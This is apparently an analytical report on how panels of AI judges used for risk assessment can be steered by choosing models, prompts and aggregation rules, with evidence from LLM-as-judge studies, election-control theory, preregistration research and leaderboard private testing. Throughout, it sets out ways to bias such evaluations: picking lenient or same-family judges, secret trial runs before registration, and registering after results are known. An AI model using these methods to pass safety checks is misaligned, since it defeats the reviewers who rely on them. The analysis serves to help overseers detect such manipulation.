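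All these experiments used classifications, ratings or preferences that could be compared with human answers. Estimates of rare future incidents could behave differently. The closest evidence comes from Squoosh, a company that sells predictions of which version of a web page will perform better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports that a panel with 16 votes was equivalent to about two independent votes. Judges with different models or prompts agreed closely with one another but only weakly with the real outcomes. This is a company's study of its own product, though the result does not make the product look good.

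Correlation can also make a steered result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues compared two significance tests on samples of 100 pairs. The test that counted every judge's vote as separate evidence found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, while the test that counted each pair as one observation, however many judges had voted on it, found one in 52%.

Selection adds to the false precision. If the developer registers the five assessors who gave the lowest answers in the invented pool, those answers lie close together, and a standard 95% confidence interval around their mean runs from 4.0% to 11.6%. The pool mean of 17.0% is well outside this interval, which is valid only if the five assessors were drawn at random.

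### Whether a robust rule solves the problem

An aggregation rule is robust if a few badly wrong answers can't move its result far. The median is the simplest example, and a developer might argue that registering it prevents a few lenient assessors from deciding the result.

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) makes a good case for such rules against ordinary failures. Some language models return malformed answers, which the surrounding software may record as zero. The smallest judge in the study failed in this way on a third of the items in one multilingual test. On a risk panel, a refusal recorded as 0% would pull the mean down in the developer's favour. *RoPoLL* proves that if a faulty judge's scores have no limit, it can move the panel's mean by any distance, however many other judges there are. Probabilities are limited to between 0% and 100%, but one member of a panel of five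 can still move the mean by up to 20 percentage points.

They recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the judges' scores. It is useful when judges rate several qualities at once. For a single number, it is the same as the ordinary median. In one test, they replaced 30% of the scores with random extreme values. A panel of three small models using the geometric median was then more accurate than a single model about 18 times the panel's combined size.

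The proof assumes that competent judges are right on average and that faulty judges make up less than half the panel. Acharya and colleagues point out that the second condition can't be relaxed, because no rule can recover the right answer from a mostly faulty panel without further information about how the faulty judges fail. The condition is reasonable for accidents, since software errors are unlikely to hit most of a panel at once, but not when someone selects the panel, because that person also decides who makes up the majority.

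The developer doesn't need faulty assessors either. All 12 answers in the invented pool could come from models that work properly but weigh the evidence differently. As with the earlier three-member panel, the developer can include the models with the highest answers and still pass under a median rule. If it registers the models that answered 6, 8, 9, 30 and 41%, the panel's mean is 18.8%, which is above the pool's mean, but its median is 9%.

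In this pool, a more robust rule makes the developer's task easier. Of the 792 panels of five, 16 pass under the mean, 53 pass if the rule drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the middle three, and 120 pass under the median. The order can change for a chooser who wants a high result. If a critic of the developer picks the panel and needs a result above 20%, 120 panels will do under the median and 172 under the mean, because the single answer of 41% raises so many averages. Whether the median makes steering easier or harder depends on how the pool's answers are spread and on the direction in which the chooser wants to move the result.

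A robust rule such as the median limits what a developer can do with one late substitution. Suppose the models on a registered panel give 6, 12, 15, 22 and 41%. If the model that gave 41% is retired and the developer replaces it with one that gives 4%, the mean falls from 19.2% to 11.8%, but the median falls only from 15% to 12%. The median can therefore protect well against accidents and single replacements after registration, but not against the original choice of panel.

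More elaborate rules weight the judges or model the dependence between them. Kohli found that stable methods of this kind closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights. Balasubramanian and colleagues got better results with a method that learns which judges tend to agree and when. It was 91.2% accurate at judging the relevance of search results, compared with 82.0% for a rule that assumes the judges are independent.

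The two studies used different tasks and baselines, so they don't establish how much such rules can achieve. Neither tested a panel that someone had selected for its answers. A rule of this kind also has to be fitted to many past cases, which someone must choose. A developer with one number from each of five assessors can learn the pattern only from earlier data, and may have some freedom over which data to use.

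### Fixed rules and chosen voters

Election theorists have studied this kind of interference for decades. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) asked whether the chairman of an election can make a favourite win without changing the voting rule or anyone's sincere vote. In one of their cases, the chairman adds voters from a list of unregistered people, and in another, the chairman removes voters from the roll. A developer does much the same when it registers a respectable rule, leaves every model's answer alone and decides which models get a vote.

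The chairman in their analysis knows every voter's preferences. They chose this worst case to find out whether some elections would be hard to rig even for a fully informed chairman. In the shift formula, this assumption corresponds to an r of 1.

A voting rule is called vulnerable to a kind of interference if a chairman can always work out quickly whether it will succeed. The rule is called resistant if the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is always fast for large elections. Plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first choices wins, is vulnerable to adding and removing voters. Each voter either helps the chairman's favourite or doesn't, so the chairman only has to count. Condorcet voting, in which the winner must beat every other candidate head to head, is resistant. One voter can tip several of these contests at once, and the effect of adding that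 voter depends on who else has been added.

A pass-or-fail decision has only two candidates, so both voting systems reduce to a majority vote. The developer can count the assessors on each side of 10%. If the rule is the mean, the developer can sort the answers and take the lowest five. The resistance of Condorcet voting could matter for a panel that ranks many systems through pairwise comparisons, where one assessor affects many of the comparisons.

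Even then, complexity gives little protection because AI panels are small. Bartholdi and colleagues note that NP-completeness describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, and that anyone can solve a small case by trying every possibility. A computer can check all 792 five-member panels in well under a second. *Weighted Electoral Control* (2013) also notes several later results suggesting that complexity may protect elections less in practice than it first appears to.

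Adding or removing voters changes the size of the electorate, which would be easy to notice if the overseer had fixed the panel at five. *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (2024) describes control by replacement, which Loreggia and colleagues introduced in 2015. This is closer to choosing a panel of fixed size, because the chairman swaps voters and has to keep the total the same. *Bribery and Control in Judgment Aggregation*, by Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, extends the study of such interference from elections to groups that combine their members' judgments, as a panel of assessors does.

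The reviewer can also measure the developer's freedom by counting how many changes the developer needs to make to the panel. Suppose an even-handed panel of five would have answered 6, 12, 15, 22 and 30%. Its mean is 17.0%, the same as the pool's, and its median is 15%. Two replacements are enough under either rule, since replacing the models that answered 22% and 30% with those that answered 4% and 8% lowers the mean to 9.0% and the median to 8%.

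If the developer has to start from all 12 models and give a reason for each exclusion, it needs to exclude five. After it removes the four most pessimistic models, the mean is still 10.8% and the median 10.5%. Removing the fifth lowers them to 9.7% and 9%.

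## Measuring how much models, prompts and rules change the answer

A chooser can only exploit differences between the available assessors. In the invented pool, the answers ranged from 4% to 41%, but real assessors could be much closer together or further apart. The five experiments discussed here varied the model, the prompt or the treatment of the verdicts while keeping the material under assessment the same. Their tasks included labelling texts, rating sentences and comparing answers. None involved estimating the probability of a future incident, so their figures are a guide to which choices matter but can't be applied directly to a risk estimate.

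### Searching for a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, which produced 13 million labels. Their 37 labelling tasks came from 21 datasets. In one task, the model classified sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. The 18 models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families, and each task had five to seven prompts. Most tasks therefore had about 90 configurations of model and prompt, before excluding any that failed to return a valid label more than 1% of the time.

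Baumann and colleagues used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For each one, they split the texts into two groups and tested whether a label was more common in one of them, for example whether Conservative manifestos contained more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. Just under half of the splits used information that came with the data, such as the author's sex, and the rest used keywords. They first ran each regression on human labels and treated the result as the truth, then repeated it with the labels from each configuration.

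A configuration makes an error if it finds a significant difference that doesn't exist, misses a real one or reverses its direction. For each task, the feasibility rate of each type of error is the share of relevant hypotheses for which at least one configuration makes that error. The published figures average these rates over the 37 tasks. The table compares them with the average error rates of the seven best models, calculated from each model's published rate.

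| Error | Average rate, seven best models | Feasible with any of 18 models | Feasible with seven best | Two prompts agree, seven best | Two models agree, seven best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a difference | 27% | 94.4% | 69.7% | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Hides a real difference | 33% | 98.1% | 68.1% | 61.4% | 62.1% |
| Reverses a real difference | 5% | 68.3% | 19.9% | 13.3% | 14.5% |

The correct conclusion was also feasible for 99.2% of the hypotheses without a real difference and 96.2% of those with one. With all 18 models available, a researcher could therefore obtain either answer to most of the questions.

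With the seven best models, searching makes a false positive about two and a half times as likely as picking a configuration at random. This is a large increase, but it would be much larger if errors were independent, because 35 configurations that each had a 27% chance of a false positive would almost always produce at least one. The real configurations tended to fail on the same hypotheses, and for 30% of the hypotheses without a difference, none of them produced a false positive.

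An interested party also usually wants a result in a particular direction. With the seven best models, a false positive was feasible in one direction for 38.3% of these hypotheses and in the other for 42.5%. These rates matter more to a developer than the 69.7% figure, because a developer gains nothing from a false result that makes its system look dangerous.

The models are also old. Larger models made fewer errors in this experiment, so current ones might leave less to exploit, but the gains were already shrinking as models grew. In the Llama family, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the average risk of a wrong conclusion from 50.3% to 36.6%, while going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it only to 31.6%.

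### When several assessors must agree

The last two columns of the table come closest to testing a panel. One requires the same model to make the same error with two prompts, and the other requires two models to make it with the same prompt. Baumann and colleagues did not combine the answers, so these columns measure agreement rather than the result of an aggregation rule.

The two-model figures do, however, apply directly to a panel of three models that share a prompt and decide by majority vote whether a difference is significant. A chooser who finds two models that invent a difference can add any third model, and the panel will still report that difference. Choosing from the seven best models, a chooser could get a false difference from such a panel for 61.1% of the hypotheses without a real one, compared with 69.7% from a single assessor. With all 18 models, the figures are 89.8% and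 94.4%.

For a five-member panel to be wrong, three models would have to make the same error, which is harder to arrange. Researchers might also prefer to take a majority vote on each text's label and then run a single regression. Some labelling errors would then cancel before the regression, but we can't tell from the agreement figures how many.

Restricting the pool to the seven best models reduced the feasibility of reversing a real difference from 68.3% to 19.9%, and requiring two models to agree reduced it further to 14.5%. Part of the first drop came from having fewer configurations to search, but it still suggests that an overseer should pay at least as much attention to the pool's quality as to the panel's size.

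In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity on scales converted to a range of 1 to 7. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. The expected reduction would be 42% if the models' leanings were independent and centred on zero, so averaging provided most of the available benefit.

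This is good evidence for panels that nobody has picked to get a particular result. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that each model tended to err in the same direction on both tasks, rating either too high or too low. Someone who knew each model's tendency could pick three that all rate too low.

Awuni and colleagues measured the effect of changing a panel's composition. They used four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) both to answer 194 prompts and to judge the answers. For each prompt, each judge compared answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, giving 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, but each saw answers from its own family.

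The reference panel had one judge from each model family. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different outcome for 18.5% of pairs. Removing one family from the reference panel changed the outcome for 2.2% to 13.4% of pairs, depending on the family. Replacing the whole panel with a Qwen judge changed 22.1% of outcomes, and replacing it with a Gemma judge changed 58.3%. The Gemma figure mostly reflects a separate fault, sensitivity to answer order, because this judge picked a different winner in 78.8% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

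To separate favouritism from quality, Awuni and colleagues tested whether the same answers received more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. They compared the same answers because a judge might support its own family more than others simply because that family's answers are better. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's answers received an average support of 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other three. All four families' answers received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and 6.7 on average.

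Judges may favour text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, per token, as text from other families. Adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, although this doesn't establish that predictability causes the favouritism.

Each judge in a panel of four supplies a quarter of the average, so replacing an unrelated judge with a related one would raise a candidate's support by about 1.7 points. The median gap between neighbours near the top of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, which ranks language models by how often judges prefer their answers, was 1.09 points. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because support and win rate are different quantities. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their measurements to build a panel that favours a particular family.

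### Why averages move less than single verdicts

The results in Yorke (2026), *Behind Aggregate Scores*, seem very different. Yorke used Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts. GPT-4.1 judged fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini under eight sets of instructions, which combined two sets of criteria with two output formats (reasoning before the verdict, or the verdict alone), each with or without a task description.

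GPT-4.1 mini's score ranged only from 49.36 to 53.87 across the eight setups, on a scale where 50 means the two models are equal. The verdicts on individual prompts were much less stable. Yorke ran the default setup three times on the same day, with the same model version and the temperature at zero. The three scores were about one point apart, but on average 21.2% of the prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. Only 26.4% of the prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs of the eight setups.

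The average stayed steady because the changes went in both directions. Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. If each change were worth half a win, 105 changes in the same direction would move the score by 10.6 points. The net change of seven moves it by only 0.7. (The actual scores differed by 1.2 points because Yorke used a finer scale.)

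Some changes don't cancel, however. Suppose a new prompt shifts every item by a shared amount b, and also shifts each item by a separate random amount with a standard deviation of w. The typical change in the average over n items is then:

typical change = √(b² + w² ÷ n)

If the shared part, b, is 3 points and the random part, w, is 8 points, a single item typically moves by 8.5 points and the average of 500 items by 3.0. Averaging removes almost all of w but none of b, and a chooser would look for b.

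The output format also had a shared effect. When the judge gave only its verdict, the score fell by 4.09 points and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. This version of the prompt also dropped several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. Putting accuracy first in the criteria changed 26.9% of outcomes but moved the score by only 0.49 points, because most of the changes cancelled out.

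Random variation can still help someone who can rerun the assessment. The three default scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the best of ten runs should beat the average by about 0.9. A gain of that size can change a model's rank, because neighbouring models on the benchmark are often less than two points apart. When Yorke scored the three identical runs by Arena-Hard's own method and compared the results with 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th.

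The 21.2% rate is probably high for an AI judge. Yorke chose two closely matched models, which produced many near-ties. The setups that returned only a verdict changed just 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes on a rerun. Yorke also cites work by Ayyagari in which four judges changed 0.13% to 9.7% of their verdicts.

Baumann and colleagues' conclusions also rested on many labels, up to about 10,000 texts per task, yet they were easy to manipulate because a significance test turns an average into a yes-or-no result. The difference needed for significance shrinks as the number of texts grows. With 250 texts in each group and a label that applies to half of them, a difference of about nine percentage points is significant. With 5,000 in each group, two points are enough. A model that mislabels one party's sentences slightly more often than the other's can therefore produce a false significant difference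 even when its random errors have cancelled out.

The developer's risk estimate is one answer to one question, like the result on a single Arena-Hard prompt rather than the score over 500 of them. It therefore has no averaging over items to reduce either random variation or the effect of wording. Averaging ten runs would reduce the random variation but not the effect of the wording. Breaking the question into many separate incident scenarios and averaging those would remove more of the randomness, but somebody would have to choose the scenarios.

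### Accurate assessors that err in one direction

Assessors can be highly accurate and still differ enough for someone to exploit the choice between them. On the two rating tasks, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 120 combinations of ten models, three prompt lengths and four rating scales. The average rating differed from the human average by 0.11 points on the 7-point scale, but two combinations could differ by up to 0.43 points for sentiment and 1.08 points for toxicity (18% of the scale).

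They also asked the ten models to mark 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answers supplied. They tested each model with three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort, making 60 combinations in all. Accuracy across these combinations ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%, with an average of 96.5%.

Leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff define as the share of an assessor's errors that wrongly pass an answer, changed much more. It fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, a drop of 28.9 percentage points. Switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, while reasoning effort made almost no difference.

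These figures are easy to misread as changes in the pass rate. Because the assessors made few errors, the effect on the pass rate is much smaller:

overstatement of the pass rate = error rate × (2 × leniency − 1)

An assessor with the average 3.5% error rate makes 21 errors on 600 answers. At 81.3% leniency, it wrongly passes 17 answers and wrongly fails 4, so the pass rate is 2.2 points too high. At 52.4%, it wrongly passes 11 and wrongly fails 10, so the pass rate is 0.2 points too high. The longer prompt therefore lowers the pass rate by about 2 points. At the same error rate, a 56.1-point difference in leniency would change the pass rate by 3.9 points.

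The same change in leniency would matter more on a harder task. If the assessors made errors on 20% of the answers, a drop of 28.9 points would lower the pass rate by nearly 12. Estimating risk is probably harder than marking answers against a key, although nobody can measure the error rate of predictions about incidents that haven't happened.

The accuracy figures may also be too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed on it, so an error that nearly all the assessors shared would count as a correct answer.

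Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient assessor, and at least 96.6% of its errors were wrongful passes. All the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the same company, so the result resembles the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that a form of self-preference might be responsible, but without answers from other models they couldn't separate favouritism from general leniency.

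### Comparing models, prompts and rules

Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, found that the most influential choice can depend on the question. They had language models simulate survey respondents answering three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Their multiverse had 2,592 cells and covered six models and 600 specifications. The choices they varied included the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the temperature and the number of examples in the prompt.

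The expected difference between the parties' supporters had a consistent direction in 95% of specifications on two of the questions and in 83% on the third. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16.0% of the variance in the answers and the model explained 6.5%. On the other two questions, the model explained the most variance.

The table compares these results with those of the other experiments. The measures differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

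| Measure | Changing the model | Changing the prompt | Changing the scale or output format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in sentiment rating, in points (Vaugrante and Hagendorff) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Average shift in toxicity rating, in points (Vaugrante and Hagendorff) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Average shift in leniency, in percentage points (Vaugrante and Hagendorff) | 23.2 | 18.1 | Not compared |
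| Outcomes changed (Yorke) | 35.0% and 38.3% | 23.3% and 26.9% | 41.6% |
| Variance explained, gun control (Crainic and colleagues) | 6.5% | 16.0% | Not compared |

Yorke's figures include changes that would appear if the same setup were rerun, which affect about 20% of outcomes. The two model swaps, to Claude and Gemini, also came from an earlier set of runs than the prompt changes.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the model is the main source of variation. This fits their leniency results, but across the two rating tasks the choice of scale had a slightly larger average effect (0.13 points) than the model (0.11) or the prompt (0.10). Most of the scale's effect on toxicity ratings came from the scale that ran from −3 to 3. They suspect the assessors read its zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic.

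Baumann and colleagues' analysis of what predicts a wrong conclusion gives little reassurance about prompts worded to get a particular answer, though it seems to be the strongest evidence that prompts hardly matter. The model's identity and accuracy together accounted for about 10% of the explained variance, and features of the prompt for about 0.1%. But the only features the analysis included were whether a prompt contained examples and how detailed it was, not its wording. The best and worst prompts for the same model differed in accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on average. The whole analysis also explained just 15% of the variation in errors.

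Prompts also give someone choosing a panel two advantages that comparisons of single assessors don't capture. One is that the models on a panel usually share a prompt. Replacing one of five models with another that answers 10 points lower reduces the panel's mean by 2 points. If adding a paragraph about the safeguards to the prompt lowers every model's answer by 3 points, the mean falls by 3. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a shared effect of this kind when longer prompts made nine of their ten models stricter.

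The other advantage of searching over prompts is that there are many more prompts than credible models. By the selection formula, the best of 100 prompts is about 1.5 times as many standard deviations from the average as the best of 12 models. The two searches therefore gain about the same if answers vary 65% as much between prompts as between models. Answers to a hundred paraphrases of one question would probably vary less than this, but answers to a hundred prompts with different background documents might vary more. Outsiders would also find an unusual document harder to recognise as suspicious than the absence of a leading model.

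The effect of the rule depends on how often verdicts conflict. In one experiment, judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues, who ran the experiment, counted these pairs as ties and found an average family advantage of 6.7 points. Dropping the pairs instead raised the advantage to 21.1 points. They don't recommend this, because the remaining pairs come disproportionately from the more consistent judges. But a party that wanted to show strong favouritism could defend dropping the pairs by saying that inconsistent verdicts contain no information.

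Across 72 combinations of tie rule, prompt source and judge size, the estimated advantage ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so these choices changed its size but not its direction. The tie rule made little difference in Yorke's experiment, where verdicts conflicted less. Yorke averaged the verdicts from the two answer orders and counted even a slight lead as a win. Counting the slightest leads as ties instead reduced the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun from 21.2% to 19.3%.

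The wording of the prompt for the developer's panel therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the list of models. A reviewer can test it cheaply by running the registered models with several other defensible prompts. If all five answers rise or fall together, the mean and the median will move with them, and changing the aggregation rule won't help.

### Results close to a pass mark

A two-point shift is harmless in most assessments, but it can change the result when the assessment is pass or fail. Suppose a system has to answer 70% of questions correctly to pass, and its true rate is 69%. With the leniency and error rates calculated above, an assessor using the shortest prompt would score it at 71.2%, and one using the longest would score it at 69.2%. The system would pass with the first and fail with the second, even though both assessors are 96.5% accurate.

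In Yorke's scores, GPT-4.1 mini beat o3-mini in all four setups where the judge reasoned first, averaging between 52.96 and 53.87. It narrowly lost in all four where the judge gave only a verdict, averaging between 49.36 and 49.92. The whole range was only 4.5 points, but the result would depend on the output format if a report named just the winner.

Individual verdicts also change more often when the result is close. On a rerun of the default setup, 43.4% of the prompts that had been exact ties changed outcome, compared with about 5% of those with the two largest margins. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that switching models changed 4.1% of all verdicts but 36.5% of those on the 47 answers that divided their assessors most.

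In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, the chance that a model's labels would show a false difference approached 70% when the human labels fell just short of showing a significant one. When a model's labels led to the wrong conclusion, the change in the estimate was often small. In about 40% of these cases, the model's estimate was not statistically distinguishable from the human one.

A reviewer should therefore compare the spread of the plausible panels' results with the distance between their average and the 10% threshold. Suppose the results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the average is 10.5%, about 43% of the panels put the developer's risk below the threshold. That share falls to 16% if the average is 13%, and to 2% if it is 16%.

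Even 2% would be enough for an informed developer. Baumann and colleagues found fewer errors when the human result was far from the significance threshold, but the error rates remained substantial, and some models reversed even strong effects.

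## Judging what the chooser knew before registering

A chooser can steer a panel only by predicting how the assessors will answer. A developer that picks five of the 12 models in the invented pool with no idea of their answers will on average get the pool's mean of 17.0%, even if it wants a figure below 10%. A reviewer can't measure how well the developer could predict the answers, which is r in the shift formula, and has to infer it from what the developer could have seen.

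### Where predictions come from

The developer can learn most from a private trial run, in which it puts the exact question and documents to every candidate model and notes the answers before registering a panel. Its predictions then differ from the registered result only because of run-to-run variation. If the lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of 10 points and the run-to-run variation has a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between a single trial and the registered run is 10² ÷ (10² + 3²) = 0.92. By the shift formula, the developer can then expect a panel mean of 8.6%, close to the 7.8% it would get with perfect predictions. If the trial and the registered run both average ten answers per model, the correlation rises to 0.99.

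Scores averaged over many items can be just as predictable. Across Yorke's eight judge setups, scores from the first and second runs correlate at 0.96, almost entirely because the setups that reasoned first scored differently from those that gave only a verdict. Among the four that reasoned first, the order in the first run did not predict the order in the second. A chooser could therefore have learned from one trial run which output format to register, but not which of those four setups.

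A developer that never tests assessors on the case at hand can still learn from testing them on similar material. Their answers on a draft of the safeguards document, or on last year's version for the previous system, may predict their answers on the final one quite well. Published comparisons, such as the leniency figures from Vaugrante and Hagendorff, also help, although a model that marks answers leniently may still be pessimistic about security.

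A developer can also select on the answers while sincerely believing that it is only removing faulty assessors. Suppose it believes its risk is about 5% and takes any answer of 15% or more as a sign that the model has misunderstood the safeguards. This leaves six of the 12 models, with answers of 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 14%. Every panel of five from these six has a mean below 10%, so the developer passes whichever five it registers.

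### When the chooser knows little

A chooser without trial runs may predict poorly, in which case it can do little steering and registration achieves most of what its supporters claim. With an r of 0.2, the developer's expected panel mean is 15.2%, only 1.8 points below the pool's. On a bell-curve approximation, the developer has about an 8% chance of a result below 10%, compared with 3% for a chooser who knows nothing.

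There are good reasons to expect a low r in some cases. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that no model was consistently the best judge and that most design choices made little difference to the ratings. Estimates of a rare incident may depend on details of the system that general experience with a model doesn't cover. A developer that chooses models by reputation could even pick ones that turn out to give unusually high estimates for its system.

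Trial runs also have a legitimate purpose, because a developer that never tries its prompt may register one that half the models refuse to answer. It can find such faults by testing the prompt on documents about an invented system, which would teach it less about how the models will answer for its real one. It would still learn something about which models are lenient, so this lowers r, but not to zero.

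### Why registration is weaker here than in a clinical trial

*Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz) uses a definition of preregistration that requires a plan "demonstrably created without access to the data that will be analyzed". A clinical trial can meet this condition because its outcomes don't exist until the patients have received the treatment. The investigators may have a good idea of what will happen from earlier studies, but they can't know how these patients will respond. To rehearse the trial in secret, they would need to recruit and treat another group of patients, which would be very expensive, and many people would know about it.

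A developer faces no such obstacle, because testing a panel before registering it takes little time and leaves no public trace. Yorke completed 17,000 calls to a judge model in one day. A developer with 12 models and 8 prompts could run all 96 assessors ten times each with 960 calls, then register whichever panel it liked.

Registration should require that nobody has generated answers to the registered question. *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* recommends that researchers upload their plans "before human observation of data". That isn't enough with AI assessors, because a short program could run every candidate, pick the most favourable panel and write the registration without anyone reading an answer.

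Maziarz recounts that ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry of clinical trials, at first required no information about a trial's primary outcome or data analysis. Those gaps allow changes after registration. A fuller form can close them, but no form can prevent a private trial run before registration.

Meta-analyses are a closer parallel because the studies they combine are usually available before anyone writes the plan. In *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses*, Sandoval-Lentisco et al. (2025) found that researchers seldom preregistered meta-analyses and disclosed only a minority of their departures from the plans. The paper concluded that this undermines preregistration's potential to reduce bias.

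### What registration has achieved in human research

The evidence from economics favours detailed plans over registration alone. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. They looked for signs of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result), such as an excess of results that only just reach significance.

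Registered trials showed almost the same excess as the others. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much more likely journals were to publish a significant result than an insignificant one. The ratio was 1.65 for registered trials and 1.67 for the rest. They found a difference only when they separated registered trials that had an analysis plan attached from those that didn't. Among results near the significance threshold, the share on the significant side was about 10 percentage points lower with a plan than without one. The publication ratio was 1.38 with a plan and 2.09 without.

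Researchers chose whether to attach a plan, and part of this difference may arise because more careful researchers were more likely to attach one. The definition of registration was also loose, since a trial counted if its authors registered it any time before its listed end date. Only 29 articles met the stricter test of registration before the trial began, and their results still showed a bump near the significance threshold.

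The evidence from psychology is less consistent. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) paired 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found neither difference. Three earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results among preregistered studies: 64% against 79%, 48% against 66% and 44% against 96%.

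The largest of these gaps came from registered reports, which van den Akker and colleagues left out of their own sample. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before data collection and commits to publishing the study whatever the result. The gap may therefore come as much from publishing disappointing results as from any restraint in the analysis. Either would be useful for a risk panel, but a developer that only posts its own plan on a registry faces neither outside review nor an obligation to publish.

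A parapsychology registry that opened in 2012 allows another comparison. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found significant results in 16% of the registered studies and 46.6% of unregistered ones from the same period. But the researchers who chose to register may have been more sceptical or more careful than those who didn't.

All these studies compare researchers who mostly had to wait for their data. They support registering the panel in detail and publishing the result whatever it is, but they can't show that registration restrains a developer who already knows the answers. Maziarz calls one version of this problem "pre-hacking". Researchers who want a novel result can register a design that differs from earlier ones in a way likely to produce it, and then follow the plan perfectly. Maziarz is describing whole fields in which many teams study the same question, but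 a developer with 96 assessors can explore as many designs on its own.

### Registering after the results are known

Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, describes a more direct abuse, in which researchers finish an experiment, write and register a plan that fits the results, and then present the results as if they came after the plan. Yamada calls this PARKing, for "pre-registering after the results are known", and argues that journals and reviewers have no way to detect it. Sharing the raw data doesn't help, because researchers can forge the dates on their files by changing a computer's clock.

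Yamada also explains why someone who would never invent data might register a study after finishing it. Fabrication is clear misconduct and carries a heavy penalty, while registering a finished study is only a small extension of ordinary practice. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* likewise predicts that this kind of fraud will be easy to conceal, and that other forms of registering after the results are known will be more common than outright fraud. A likely example is a developer that tries several prompts and then registers the one that "works".

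Yamada expected PARKing to be easiest for well-funded laboratories, because it means paying for experiments and throwing away those that fail. AI assessors remove most of this cost. The developer can also run the registered panel again after the registration date and get nearly the same answer, so it has authentic records and doesn't need to pass off an old result as a new one.

This also weakens Yamada's proposed remedy of having other laboratories repeat the study. Repeating a study with new participants can expose a result that depended on luck. But if a developer has chosen five models because they are consistently lenient, anyone who reruns the panel on the same documents will get the same low estimate. A successful rerun shows that the developer reported the panel's answer honestly, but not how the developer chose the panel.

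A related abuse works even if the chooser can't predict the answers. Researchers register many nearly identical studies and report only the successful ones, which Yamada calls overissuing. A panel of five drawn by lot from the invented pool passes the developer under the median rule 15% of the time. If the developer draws and registers five such panels independently, the chance that at least one passes is 56%.

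### Private testing on a public leaderboard

AI companies have already selected among private results on a large scale, though they were choosing which model to submit rather than which assessor to use. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models using scores calculated from public votes. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies tested many private variants of a model there without having to publish every score. It identified 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

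To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A company that could publish the better score of each pair would move up the ranking, and in the first case it would do so without improving the model.

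Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the bias comes from choosing the highest of several noisy scores. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest score among 27 identical copies would then be about 22 points above their average.

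Arena's criticism of the simulated gains is stronger. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the result depends on a spread they chose arbitrarily. Its own analysis gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That would fit a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for scores based on more votes. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena is defending its own rules.

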